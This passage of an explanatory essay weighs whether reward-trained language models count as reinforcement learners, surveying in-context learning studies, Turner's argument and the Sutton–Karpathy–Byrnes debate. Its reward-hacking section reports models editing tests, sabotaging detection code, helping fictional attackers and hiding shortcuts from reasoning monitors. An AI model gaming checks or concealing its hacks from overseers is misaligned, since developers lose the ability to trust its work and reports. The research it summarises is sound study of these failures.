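| Refusing harmful requests (WildGuardTest) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 24.5 |

Reward training lowered the model's scores by 6 to 9 points on each of the last four tests. Supervised fine-tuning lowered them far more, but it also taught the model much more mathematics, so this comparison, unlike Shenfeld and colleagues', isn't at equal performance on the new task. Gemma is a fairer case. Supervised fine-tuning barely changed its overall mathematics scores, and it still did worse on all 14 tests in other subjects.

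Some of these losses may be changes in behavior rather than lost knowledge. In one tool-use example, the base model made a single correct request for facts about axolotls. After reward training, Qwen made the same request but then made up the rest of the exchange and repeated the request several times, so the test marked it wrong.

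## Whether a trained model learns from reward in use, or pursues it

All the changes described so far happened while an algorithm was adjusting the model's parameters. After the developer freezes the parameters, the model might still improve at a task when rewards appear in the text it is reading. It might also try to obtain rewards. The fact that a model was trained with rewards does not establish that it does either.

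### Learning to learn from recorded attempts

A model does *in-context reinforcement learning* when it improves by trial and error while its parameters stay fixed. Its *context*, the input it is processing, includes its earlier attempts and their rewards, which change how it acts.

In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed that imitation can produce the ability to learn from reward in use. They ran ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms on many small tasks and saved the learning histories, from the first aimless attempts to the final skilled ones. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict the next action from the history so far, using the usual cross-entropy loss.

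In one task, Dark Room, the agent has 20 steps to find an invisible goal on a 9-by-9 grid. A history may show many episodes of wandering, then a reward on one square, then increasingly direct routes to it. To predict the next action well, the network has to identify the rewarded square and produce a slightly more direct route to it than those in earlier episodes.

Laskin and colleagues then froze the network and let it fill its context with its own attempts at new tasks, and it improved from episode to episode. In a task with a hidden key and a hidden door, it performed almost as well as possible, although its training had covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible arrangements. The same kind of network trained only on expert play mostly failed to explore. Near-optimal learning required a context long enough to hold two to four episodes, because a shorter context contains little improvement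 for the network to copy.

MENACE was trained by reward, but it no longer learns from reward once its beads are frozen. This network, by contrast, was itself trained by imitation, with rewards only as part of the data, yet it learns from reward in use.

### Choosing between buttons

General-purpose language models have had no such training. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems. In the main problem, a model could press any of five buttons, and the prompt contained the results so far. One button gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the others did so 40% of the time.

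The only set-up that explored well gave GPT-4 a hint to explore, room to reason in writing, and each button's average, calculated by a program. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 abandoned the best button early in more than 60% of runs and never returned to it.

Always picking the highest average so far produces this kind of failure. Suppose a player tries each button once. There is a 40% chance that the best button pays nothing and an 87% chance that at least one of the others pays. In the 35% of games where both happen, the best button's average is zero, and any button that paid keeps an average above zero however often it fails later. The player therefore never tries the best button again.

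Newer models can do much better, as long as the options have meaningless names. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave models three options worth 75, 50 and 25 points. In the results below, the points never varied, so trying each option once would have been enough to find the best. Scores run from 0, for always choosing the best option, to 1, for always choosing the worst. A standard bandit algorithm scored 0.15.

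| Names of the options | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1 32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Best called "Highest", worst "Lowest" | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Best called "Lowest", worst "Highest" | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

Two of the models often stopped exploring after an option called "Highest" gave them 25 points. The models explored much more when the rewards were −25, −50 and −75, even though the gaps between the options were the same. Austin and colleagues suggest that models compare rewards with a scale learned in pretraining, so they treat any positive number as success.

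*When Do We Need LLMs?*, a 2026 paper, describes related faults from 2025 tests, in which models were too greedy, favoured frequent actions and sometimes failed to act on their knowledge.

### Learning from scores or copying attempts

In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) had models sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories. After each guess, they told the model only whether it was right. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 6.2% to 72.2% with no change to its parameters. When the researchers removed or inverted the feedback, almost no gain remained.

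The best method, however, showed the model a random sample of its correct answers and left out its mistakes. When every mistake stayed in the context, the models did not learn effectively. This may be partly because "wrong" rules out only one of 77 categories, while "right" identifies the answer. A program therefore did some of the learning by discarding failures, much as rejection fine-tuning does in training. The model still had to find the correct answers by guessing and then generalise from them.

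A year later, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, claimed that reinforcement learning emerges in language models during use. They showed the model its earlier attempts at a problem, with a score for each, and instructed it alternately to try something new and to improve on its best attempts. In the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24, GPT-4.1 both made the attempts and scored them. It solved 90% of problems within 50 attempts, compared with 49% when it made independent attempts.

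Results got worse when Song and colleagues set every score to zero. But a zero marks an attempt as a failure, which is different from giving no score. Better evidence comes from their test in which a model had to reproduce the abstracts of papers published after its training. Its attempts kept getting closer over 200 rounds, while independent sampling soon levelled off. The model could not have learned those abstracts in training, so the scores must have guided it.

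Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, isolated the effect of rewards more carefully. Qwen-3.5-9B improved with experience at programming and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments that Song and colleagues had also used. It improved almost as much when the rewards were inverted, random or missing.

In another test, six models saw the same earlier programs with different rewards attached. True rewards beat both random and inverted ones in only 14 of 360 cases. That count is harsh, because ties went against the true rewards and in 213 cases the examples didn't help at all. Kwon and colleagues also measured how often Qwen repeated the worst or best program in its context:

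| What the prompt contained | Repeated the worst program | Repeated the best program |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| The task and earlier programs | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| The same, with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |

Seeing a program made the model more likely to write it again, even if the program was bad. The true rewards shifted the model toward better programs, but Kwon and colleagues estimate that this effect was only about 14% as large as the effect of showing the program. Attempts with shuffled or corrupted content helped about as much as real ones. The researchers conclude that most of this improvement is ordinary *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

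The papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. A score helps when it gives the model information it lacks, such as which category a bank uses or what an unseen abstract contains, but it adds little when the model can already write the program. In 2026, misleading names still caused problems and models still tended to copy failures. However, Austin, Kwon and their colleagues tested small or inexpensive models, and the strongest ones may do better.

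### Prediction errors inside the network

Behaviour alone doesn't show how a model uses rewards, so Demircan, Saanum and colleagues examined the internals of Llama 3 70B in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024). In their main task, the model went left or right to one of two places, then chose again and received a reward. The first choice itself never brought a reward, so the model had to judge it by what followed. Llama often learned the best route, and its choices fitted a standard value-learning algorithm better than one based only on immediate reward. The 8-billion-parameter version did no better than chance.

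Such algorithms learn from the *temporal-difference error*, the change in estimated value plus any reward just received, which PPO also uses to assign credit. Demircan and colleagues trained a second network to separate Llama's internal activity into distinct features, one of which tracked this error with a correlation of 0.58. Switching that feature off made Llama play worse and less like the value-learning algorithm. Switching off an unrelated feature did not make its play less like the algorithm's.

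This is causal evidence that one model, Llama, computes something like a temporal-difference error on small tasks. It doesn't show that Llama pursues reward, because similar signals appeared when Llama learned to predict a random walk through a network of places, a task with no reward.

Later work suggests the same. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports neurons that encode such errors while a model reasons. Here, the error is the change in the model's expected success from one paragraph to the next. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that a transformer with suitable parameters can combine scored examples in a way that resembles REINFORCE, but does not prove that training produces those parameters.

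### Turner's argument

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that people were wrong to expect trained systems to seek reward. He defined a *reward optimiser* by its choices. For example, an agent rewarded in training for eating pizza is a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without the pizza to getting the pizza without the reward.

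Turner argues from how the update works. In REINFORCE and PPO, the reward sets how strongly training reinforces actions the model has already taken. The model doesn't need to receive the reward as an input or represent it. A high reward strengthens whatever process inside the network led to the action.

A coding agent rewarded for passing tests might look for the cause of a bug, for any change that passes the tests, or for whatever earns reward. If all three lead it to write the same fix, they earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. What training strengthens then depends on which one the model was already using. A behaviour the model never tries, such as altering the record of its rewards, earns nothing, so training can't reinforce it directly.

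*Two notions of a goal* draws a related distinction between the states an agent acts to bring about and the measure of success used to train it. Once training ends, the agent continues to act, but the measure has no further effect on it.

### Replies to Turner

*When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer gwern, who replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. AlphaZero is a clear example, because it searches for moves that it predicts will lead to a win. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay's claims to policy gradient methods that are model-free, meaning they don't learn to predict how the environment will respond, such as PPO and REINFORCE.

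That limit still applies to the usual methods for language models. But a language model can make such predictions without a separate planner, because its pretraining text describes software tests, exam marking and reinforcement learning itself. It can represent the grading process and act on its prediction of what the grader will accept.

Training may favour models that pursue reward. Suppose 5% of a developer's tasks have a faulty test that only a wrong program can pass. A model that always writes the correct program earns a reward on 95% of tasks, while one that works out what each test accepts can earn it on all of them. If one in eight attempts at a faulty task passes the test, GRPO assigns that attempt an advantage of +2.65.

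This reply accepts Turner's account of the update and disputes what people usually infer from it. Reward need not become what a model pursues, but selection can favour pursuing something close to it. The possibilities make different predictions:

| What the model has learned | Response to a new kind of check | Response to an offer of reward without any task |
|---|---|---|
| Particular shortcuts | Tries its old shortcuts | Has no special interest |
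| To satisfy the grader | Looks for what the new check accepts | Has no special interest |
| To obtain reward | Looks for what the new check accepts | Takes the reward |

Kwon and colleagues' results with inverted rewards are slight evidence that models don't have a general drive towards anything labelled "reward". A model with that drive should have copied the failures labelled as successes, and its performance should have collapsed. However, a model might treat a number in a prompt differently from the reward that trained it.

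### Evidence from reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means scoring well without doing the intended task. A coding agent might edit the tests or write a program that only prints the expected answers. Over-optimising a reward model is another form.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the wider effects of reward hacking. They gave a pretrained model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in unrelated tests. For example, it cooperated with fictional attackers. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

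Simple pursuit of reward doesn't explain the model's wider misbehaviour well, because helping a fictional attacker earned it no reward. Learning a few coding tricks doesn't explain it either. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Since cheating was still rewarded, the difference must come from what the model learned about the act, perhaps that it was the sort of system that breaks rules. This supports Turner's claim that reward strengthens whatever produced the behaviour, though here the result was worse than a narrow habit.

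A later replication with open models, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found consistent reward hacking, but serious misbehaviour beyond the hacking itself appeared in only some tests. With a KL penalty, the models learned to hack while their written reasoning described properly solving the problem, possibly because the reference model seldom writes about cheating and the penalty therefore discouraged them from mentioning it.

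Hacking can also spread without any reward training. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after models were trained to imitate minor cheating, their rate of successful hacking on tasks where it would cause serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks with no oversight also raised the rate on tasks where hacking required evading oversight, from 23% to 50%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably made it easier for the hacking to transfer. Still, imitation alone was enough to increase hacking, so frequent hacking doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to pursue reward.

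Google accidentally produced a clear example of selection by reward. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms, fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (results quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

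If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often throughout.

The result fits Turner's account. The model was penalized for mentioning a shortcut, while an unmentioned shortcut could still earn reward, so it could have learned not to mention shortcuts without ever intending to hide them. But a model that understood the grader and deliberately concealed its shortcuts would show the same pattern. The two explanations are even harder to tell apart here because researchers would normally look for intent in the written reasoning, which the penalty had altered.

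Researchers can instead measure selection as it happens. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for estimating which training pressures make a trait more or less common. This method could help researchers tell whether a penalty reduces cheating or only the mention of it.

Developers may already be reducing cheating. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a December report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Reward training therefore doesn't make frequent cheating inevitable. But the lower rate doesn't show whether a model avoids shortcuts because it has learned to do the task properly or because it expects the grader to catch them.

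## The dispute over calling these systems reinforcement learners

The dispute is about whether large pretrained models belong in the same category as AlphaZero. Both sides mostly agree on how developers build the models: they fit a network to human text, reward some of its responses, then freeze it and release it. The best-known sceptic is Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook and shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning.

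### No goal and no consequences

The fullest version of the case is in *Richard Sutton*, the transcript of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview with Sutton. For Sutton, experience means doing something, seeing what happens and learning from that. Language models learn from records of a situation and what a person did in it.

Patel suggested that a language model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this isn't a goal because "it doesn't change the world." The model's predictions don't affect which tokens it receives. Sutton argues that without a goal, no response is right or wrong, so a model talking to a user can't find out that it should have said something else.

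Many researchers treat pretraining as a head start for later reward training, but Sutton denies that it can be one. He argues that prior knowledge is a first guess about some truth, which the learner can later check. If nothing makes one response better than another, there is no truth to guess about.

Sutton also argues that these models predict only what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. Patel objected that a model can give a sensible forecast of a user's reply when asked. Sutton answered that if the user then does something else, the model won't be surprised, in the sense that it won't change.

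Part of this argument is wrong as stated, because pretraining text includes both sides of conversations, and computer commands followed by their output. A base model has therefore been trained to predict replies and consequences as well as actions. The point about surprise is stronger, since a bad prediction changes the model's parameters during pretraining, but after release it changes only the text the model is currently reading.

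The argument about head starts no longer applies once a developer adds a reward. In the same interview, Sutton says that reinforcement learning defines the right thing to do as whatever brings reward, and that people can therefore supply knowledge about it in advance. A base model that solves a competition problem in one attempt out of four has such knowledge, which can be checked against the answer key. When Patel brought up models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton accepted that such models "can have a goal to find the proof". But he said that mathematics resembles planning, where the consequences follow from the assumptions, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world.

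Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that can use more computation. Sutton accepts that a developer could in principle train a system on human text and then have it learn from experience, but he predicts this will turn out badly because, he says, it always has in practice. He speculates that researchers get locked into the human-knowledge approach.

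In July 2026 Sutton left the startup Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. His announcement, quoted in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026), called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". The lab aims to build an agent that keeps learning on about 20 watts, the power a human brain uses. Under Sutton's proposed design, OaK (options and knowledge), an agent would set its own subproblems, learn a skill for bringing about each relevant feature of its situation, and use those skills to plan in large steps. But Sutton told a conference in July that nobody can build it yet, according to a Chinese news report, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (Hu, 2026). There is therefore no finished OaK system to compare with language models.

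### Learning mainly from experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, shares much of this view. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitation can reach human competence in many tasks but probably can't go far beyond it. They argue that good human data is running out and doesn't include theorems nobody has proved yet. An agent that learns from its own interactions can generate harder and more useful data as it improves.

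"Welcome to the Era of Experience" calls for agents that learn over months or years instead of one short exchange, and that interact through sensors and software as well as text. It also calls for *grounded* rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. Human feedback can be grounded, as when someone eats a cake and reports that it was good. An expert who approves the recipe after only reading it is prejudging the result, and most RLHF labelling is of this kind.

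Users would still need a way to steer such an agent. Silver and Sutton suggest a network that turns a request like "improve my fitness" into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjusts how it combines them when the user is dissatisfied. This reward is also learned, so an agent could presumably over-optimise it. Silver and Sutton accept that correcting the reward over time does not guarantee perfect alignment.

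This kind of learner also gets more information than the one bit in a pass-or-fail result. Sutton told Patel that an agent should use everything it senses to learn a model of what its actions lead to, and that reward is a small but crucial part of that model.

Silver and Sutton count today's methods as reinforcement learning. In a footnote, they define a reinforcement learning algorithm as one that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error, adapting "by any means", including within a model's context. Training on verifiable rewards fits that definition, and they refer to RLHF as part of "human-centric RL". They criticise developers for leaving out many of the field's ideas, such as value functions, exploration and world models, and for letting human judgement limit performance. They cite DeepSeek-R1 as a sign that the change they want may have begun.

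AlphaProof, one of their main examples, learned from human data as well as experience. Before reaching medal standard at the 2024 mathematical olympiad, it was exposed to about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Although its own attempts outnumbered the human proofs by about a thousand to one, it may still have needed the human proofs.

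Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* reported in January 2026 that Silver was leaving to start Ineffable Intelligence. The company uses no pretraining and no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, which invested in it. If the company succeeds outside games, that would be much better evidence for Sutton's position than another argument about AlphaZero.

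### A rich inheritance

Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, replied to Sutton's interview with the example of a newborn zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It couldn't do this if it had to start by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learning policy would. Evolution has already given it a brain that nearly works. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they have a large amount of internet text to train on, so Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". For both the model and the zebra, learning from reward comes afterwards.

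Karpathy agrees with Sutton that animals don't learn by supervised learning, because nobody operates a young animal's muscles to show it the right action. He thinks a person who studies a worked example is more like a model that has the example in its context and earns a reward for solving the problem. But he doubts that AlphaZero proves much about the messy real world, since Go is "essentially a harder version of tic tac toe".

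The zebra example counters the claim that a real learner has to start from nothing, but it is a looser comparison for pretraining. A mammal's genome has roughly 3 billion letters, which fit into about 750 megabytes, while a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up 2 terabytes. The genome is too small to specify every connection in the zebra's brain, so the zebra must inherit something closer to a plan for growing a brain than to a finished set of parameters. Evolution also selected that plan by its consequences, because zebras that couldn't run died, whereas pretraining copies what people wrote whether or not it worked.

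Karpathy concludes that developers are making "ghosts", imperfect replicas of humanity's documents, and that further training might or might not make them more like animals.

People who train these models often see a reward-trained model as an ordinary reinforcement learning policy with a good starting point. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Jason Wei writes that training usually starts with imitation to get the success rate above zero, and that the model then does best by learning from its own attempts, because its strengths differ from people's. Clay and colleagues also call this training reinforcement learning.

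The history of Go supports those who call these systems reinforcement learners. The first AlphaGo learned to imitate human players before it improved through self-play, and people still call it a reinforcement learner. Sutton objects to starting with imitation because AlphaZero, which used no human games, became stronger. That is a reason to expect better results without imitation, but it doesn't show that AlphaGo should be reclassified. The comparison also isn't a clean test of imitation, because AlphaZero's design had changed in other ways.

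### Where the abilities came from

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) focuses on which stage of training explains what the finished model can do. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, he argues that it is mostly imitation, and that reward training, though significant, contributes far less.

An invented example shows what he means. Suppose a network with random settings would complete a task with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Imitation raises this to 0.1%, and reward training raises it to 90%. Each doubling of the probability counts as one bit of selection:

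imitation: log₂(10⁻³/10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322 bits

reward training: log₂(0.9/0.001) ≈ 10 bits.

Byrnes still thinks reward training matters, because a model that succeeds 90% of the time is useful and one that succeeds 0.1% of the time usually isn't. He expects companies to do more reward training.

He also cites the written reasoning of current models. Rewards for correct answers don't depend on whether people can read the reasoning, so heavy reward training should let the reasoning drift away from ordinary language. Since people can still mostly read it, he concludes that reward training hasn't transformed the models. However, developers sometimes reward readability directly, as DeepSeek did for R1, which weakens this evidence. One commenter also pointed out that a model's internal processing might change a great deal while its sentences stayed readable.

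Byrnes cares where a model's abilities come from because he thinks it affects safety. Imitation produces behaviour within the human range, which can still be bad. Reward training strengthens whatever raises the score, and he expects abilities created that way to come with ruthless behaviour. He cites Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, which he says had no reward training. It behaved badly, but in a recognisably human way. He thinks models get some niceness from human text, and that further training on verifiable rewards dilutes it.

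In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter defend the related claim that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. If they and Byrnes are right, a regulator would want to know how a model acquired its capabilities as well as how capable it is.

The number of bits that reward training adds doesn't show how safe a model is. Suppose a pretrained model can write a program equally well with or without a hidden back door. Training that makes it choose one version every time adds a single bit. Commenters on Byrnes's essay objected similarly that a model's goals may take far less information than its knowledge of pastry shops and still matter far more. Byrnes largely agreed. Another comment asked why companies would spend perhaps a fifth of their computing power on reward training if it added little to *capabilities*, as one of his headings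 said. Byrnes reworded the heading to refer to *information content* instead.

Experiments also make the distinction between the two kinds of training less clear. Models that only imitated minor cheating went on to cheat in more harmful tasks, so imitation doesn't guarantee restraint. Shenfeld and colleagues found that, at equal performance on a new task, reward training moved a model less far from its starting point than supervised fine-tuning on outside examples did. A comment on Byrnes's earlier essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* raises the more hopeful possibility that rewarding a model that imitates people will produce an agent with human-like goals. Nobody knows how much reward training it would take to override what the model learned from imitating people.

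Developers are making more use of reinforcement learning. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reports that OpenAI increased pretraining about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and describes a later shift towards reinforcement learning on top of pretrained models.

If one company trains a model with rewards and another fine-tunes its own model on the first model's published reasoning, Byrnes, unlike everyone else here, also counts the second model's new abilities as coming from reinforcement learning. By this standard, a small model trained on R1's solutions has abilities from reinforcement learning even if it never received a reward. This classification makes sense for someone studying what selected a behaviour, but it would confuse anyone who wants to know which algorithm a developer ran.

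### Four possible requirements

Much of the disagreement about the name arises because people have different requirements and don't state them. Some require only that rewards drive the updates. Others also require the learner to explore, to act in an environment outside itself, or to keep learning after release. The table applies these requirements to four systems.

| Requirement | Base model | RLHF chatbot | Coding agent trained on tests | AlphaZero |
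|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards drive the updates | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tries its own actions in training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acts in an outside environment | No | Barely | Yes | Partly |
| Updates its parameters in use | No | No | No | No |

A base model fails all four, so Sutton's description fits it well. Calling it a reinforcement learner because its loss can be rewritten as a policy gradient would make the term cover almost any trained network.

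Resemblance to supervised learning, the main complaint in *RL in Name Only?*, can't be enough to disqualify a system, because it would also rule out AlphaZero. AlphaZero's network learned to copy the moves its search ranked highest and to predict who would win. Both updates have a supervised form, and the reward came from the results of games.

Systems differ in how much they explore. A chatbot in RLHF rarely samples anything that pretraining made very unlikely. AlphaZero explored far more widely because it started from random play and added noise to its choices. A definition of reinforcement learning that requires only some exploration would include both systems, but one that requires exploration free of human habits would exclude even the first AlphaGo, which was initially trained on human games.

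The chatbot and the coding agent differ in their environments: the chatbot gets only a score, while the coding agent has to deal with whatever the computer returns. AlphaZero fits this distinction awkwardly because it knew the rules exactly and played against a copy of itself. If an environment has to contain consequences that the learner can't work out in advance, the coding agent meets that requirement more clearly than AlphaZero does. Excluding the chatbot for having almost no environment would also exclude bandit problems, which have no more of an environment but get a chapter in Sutton and Barto's textbook.

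The last requirement excludes everything in the table. DeepMind finished training AlphaZero before entering it in matches, and it did not learn from the games it lost there. Anyone who denies that a released language model is a reinforcement learner because its parameters are frozen has to say the same about AlphaZero in a match. That position is consistent, but it treats "reinforcement learner" as a description of what a system is currently doing, so a system can stop being one when its developer ends training.

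The coding agent therefore meets every one of the four requirements that AlphaZero meets. Requiring a system to learn from scratch would exclude the coding agent, but anyone proposing this would have to explain why earlier training disqualifies it from being called a reinforcement learner when it didn't disqualify AlphaGo.

### Learning that doesn't stop

Sutton would probably accept the awkward result about AlphaZero. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about Oak Lab, he says that "All learning is continual" and that the field has become strange for needing the phrase *continual learning*, which means learning during normal operation, without a separate training phase.

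Sutton's reason is what he and Javed call the *big world hypothesis*: the world is so much more complicated than any agent or simulator that whatever an agent knows is an approximation and soon needs correcting. For example, a new employee becomes useful by learning how one company works and what its clients like, and no developer could have put all of that into the training data. Sutton told Patel that the dream behind language models is to teach an agent everything beforehand, and that examples like this show why it can't work.

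Continual learning is hard for current networks. Besides suffering catastrophic forgetting, a network that trains for a long time can lose its ability to learn anything new. Sutton's group has proposed *continual backpropagation*, which keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units to new random values. Sutton says forgetting is "totally curable" with ideas like this, but Oak Lab has not yet shown this in a network the size of a leading language model.

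Language models have partial substitutes for continual learning. They can adapt to what is in their context, but they lose everything learned there when the conversation ends, which *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares to a form of amnesia. Karpathy points to another substitute, files of notes that an agent reads at the start of a session. If a coding agent records why a test failed on Monday and avoids the same mistake on Tuesday, it has adapted its behaviour through trial and error, and Silver and Sutton's footnote seems to allow calling this reinforcement learning.

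Byrnes doubts that notes and long contexts can extend a model's abilities very far. In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026), he argues that evidence in a context can only help a model choose among ideas it can already represent, and that it would need some ideas well outside that range. A program that kept collecting data and updating the parameters might solve this, but then the continual learning would come from the program rather than from imitation. The title is too strong if taken literally, since Laskin and colleagues did train a network to imitate a learning algorithm. However, their network found hidden goals on small grids, a much simpler task than developing a new science.

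A company could already record which of a coding agent's changes users accept and use that record to update the model every night. The agent would then learn from rewards throughout its working life, with a delay of up to a day. It might forget old skills or learn to please careless users, which would be serious engineering problems. But whether it counted as a continual learner would depend on how often somebody ran the training code. That seems a poor reason to put two otherwise identical networks in different categories, although training frequency could greatly affect how useful they are.

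### Whether generation can lead to discovery

In a June 2026 speech, Sutton made a more testable claim. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he divided discovery into three steps: producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work. He argued that a purely generative model can do the first, and may produce something both new and good, but loses the good idea because it can't tell it from something new and worthless.

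Sutton limits the criticism to "ordinary" generative AI, which doesn't evaluate its own output as it runs. He says several other systems, including AlphaGo, AlphaProof and Claude Code (Anthropic's programming agent), are already capable of true discovery. Claude Code uses a language model, but it can also run a program to find out whether it works.

Training on verifiable rewards has all three steps in Sutton's account of discovery, because it samples attempts, checks them and updates the model. His account therefore gives a reason to count this training as reinforcement learning, whatever he thinks of pretraining.

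His list also includes AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which Yoav Goldberg has raised as an objection. DeepMind trained it mainly by supervised learning, on structures that laboratories had already determined, rather than by rewarding it for shapes it tried. One could reply that AlphaFold evaluates its output, since it estimates how accurate each part of a structure is likely to be. But it learned to do that from data too, which would mean that supervised learning can supply the missing step. If the evaluation comes instead from scientists who test the predictions, then a plain language model whose ideas people test should qualify as well. Either way, the distinction between systems that can discover things and systems that can't doesn't match the distinction between reinforcement learning and supervised learning.

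In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* The result was new and correct, so a language model can take part in discovery.

Whether it refutes Sutton depends on how OpenAI trained and ran the model. OpenAI has used reward training for its reasoning models since o1, so it probably used it for this one too, which would put the model among the systems that Sutton exempts. But this is an inference from related models, and it doesn't show how much the rewards contributed. The answer also depends on who evaluated the model's ideas. If the model tested them and abandoned the bad ones, it did what Sutton asks for, but if staff picked one good proof from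 thousands of bad ones, they supplied the evaluation.

Byrnes draws the opposite lesson from the same proof. He argues that mathematicians with the right background could understand it quickly using concepts they already knew, whereas a student needs years to reach the frontier of number theory. In his view, reward training added a small step to an enormous body of human work that the model had absorbed by imitation. AlphaZero, by contrast, surpassed centuries of human knowledge about chess and Go in training runs that he puts at 72 hours.

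This describes one result fairly, but it sets a demanding standard for discovery. Most human mathematicians also add small steps to what they learned from others, and nobody concludes that they only imitate. Byrnes wrote in July 2026, and AI systems have resolved more famous problems since, so a single proof from May can't show how large a step these methods can take.

An experiment could distinguish between the explanations better than finished proofs do. Researchers could take a large model trained only to imitate human text, give it a proof checker and many attempts at open problems, and compare it with a reward-trained version of the same model that had the same checker and the same amount of compute. If the imitator solved about as many problems, the checker would account for most of what Sutton attributes to learning from experience. If it solved far fewer, reward training would deserve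 more credit than Byrnes gives it. The imitator's training text would have to exclude any reasoning written by reward-trained models, which is hard to arrange now that so much of it is online.
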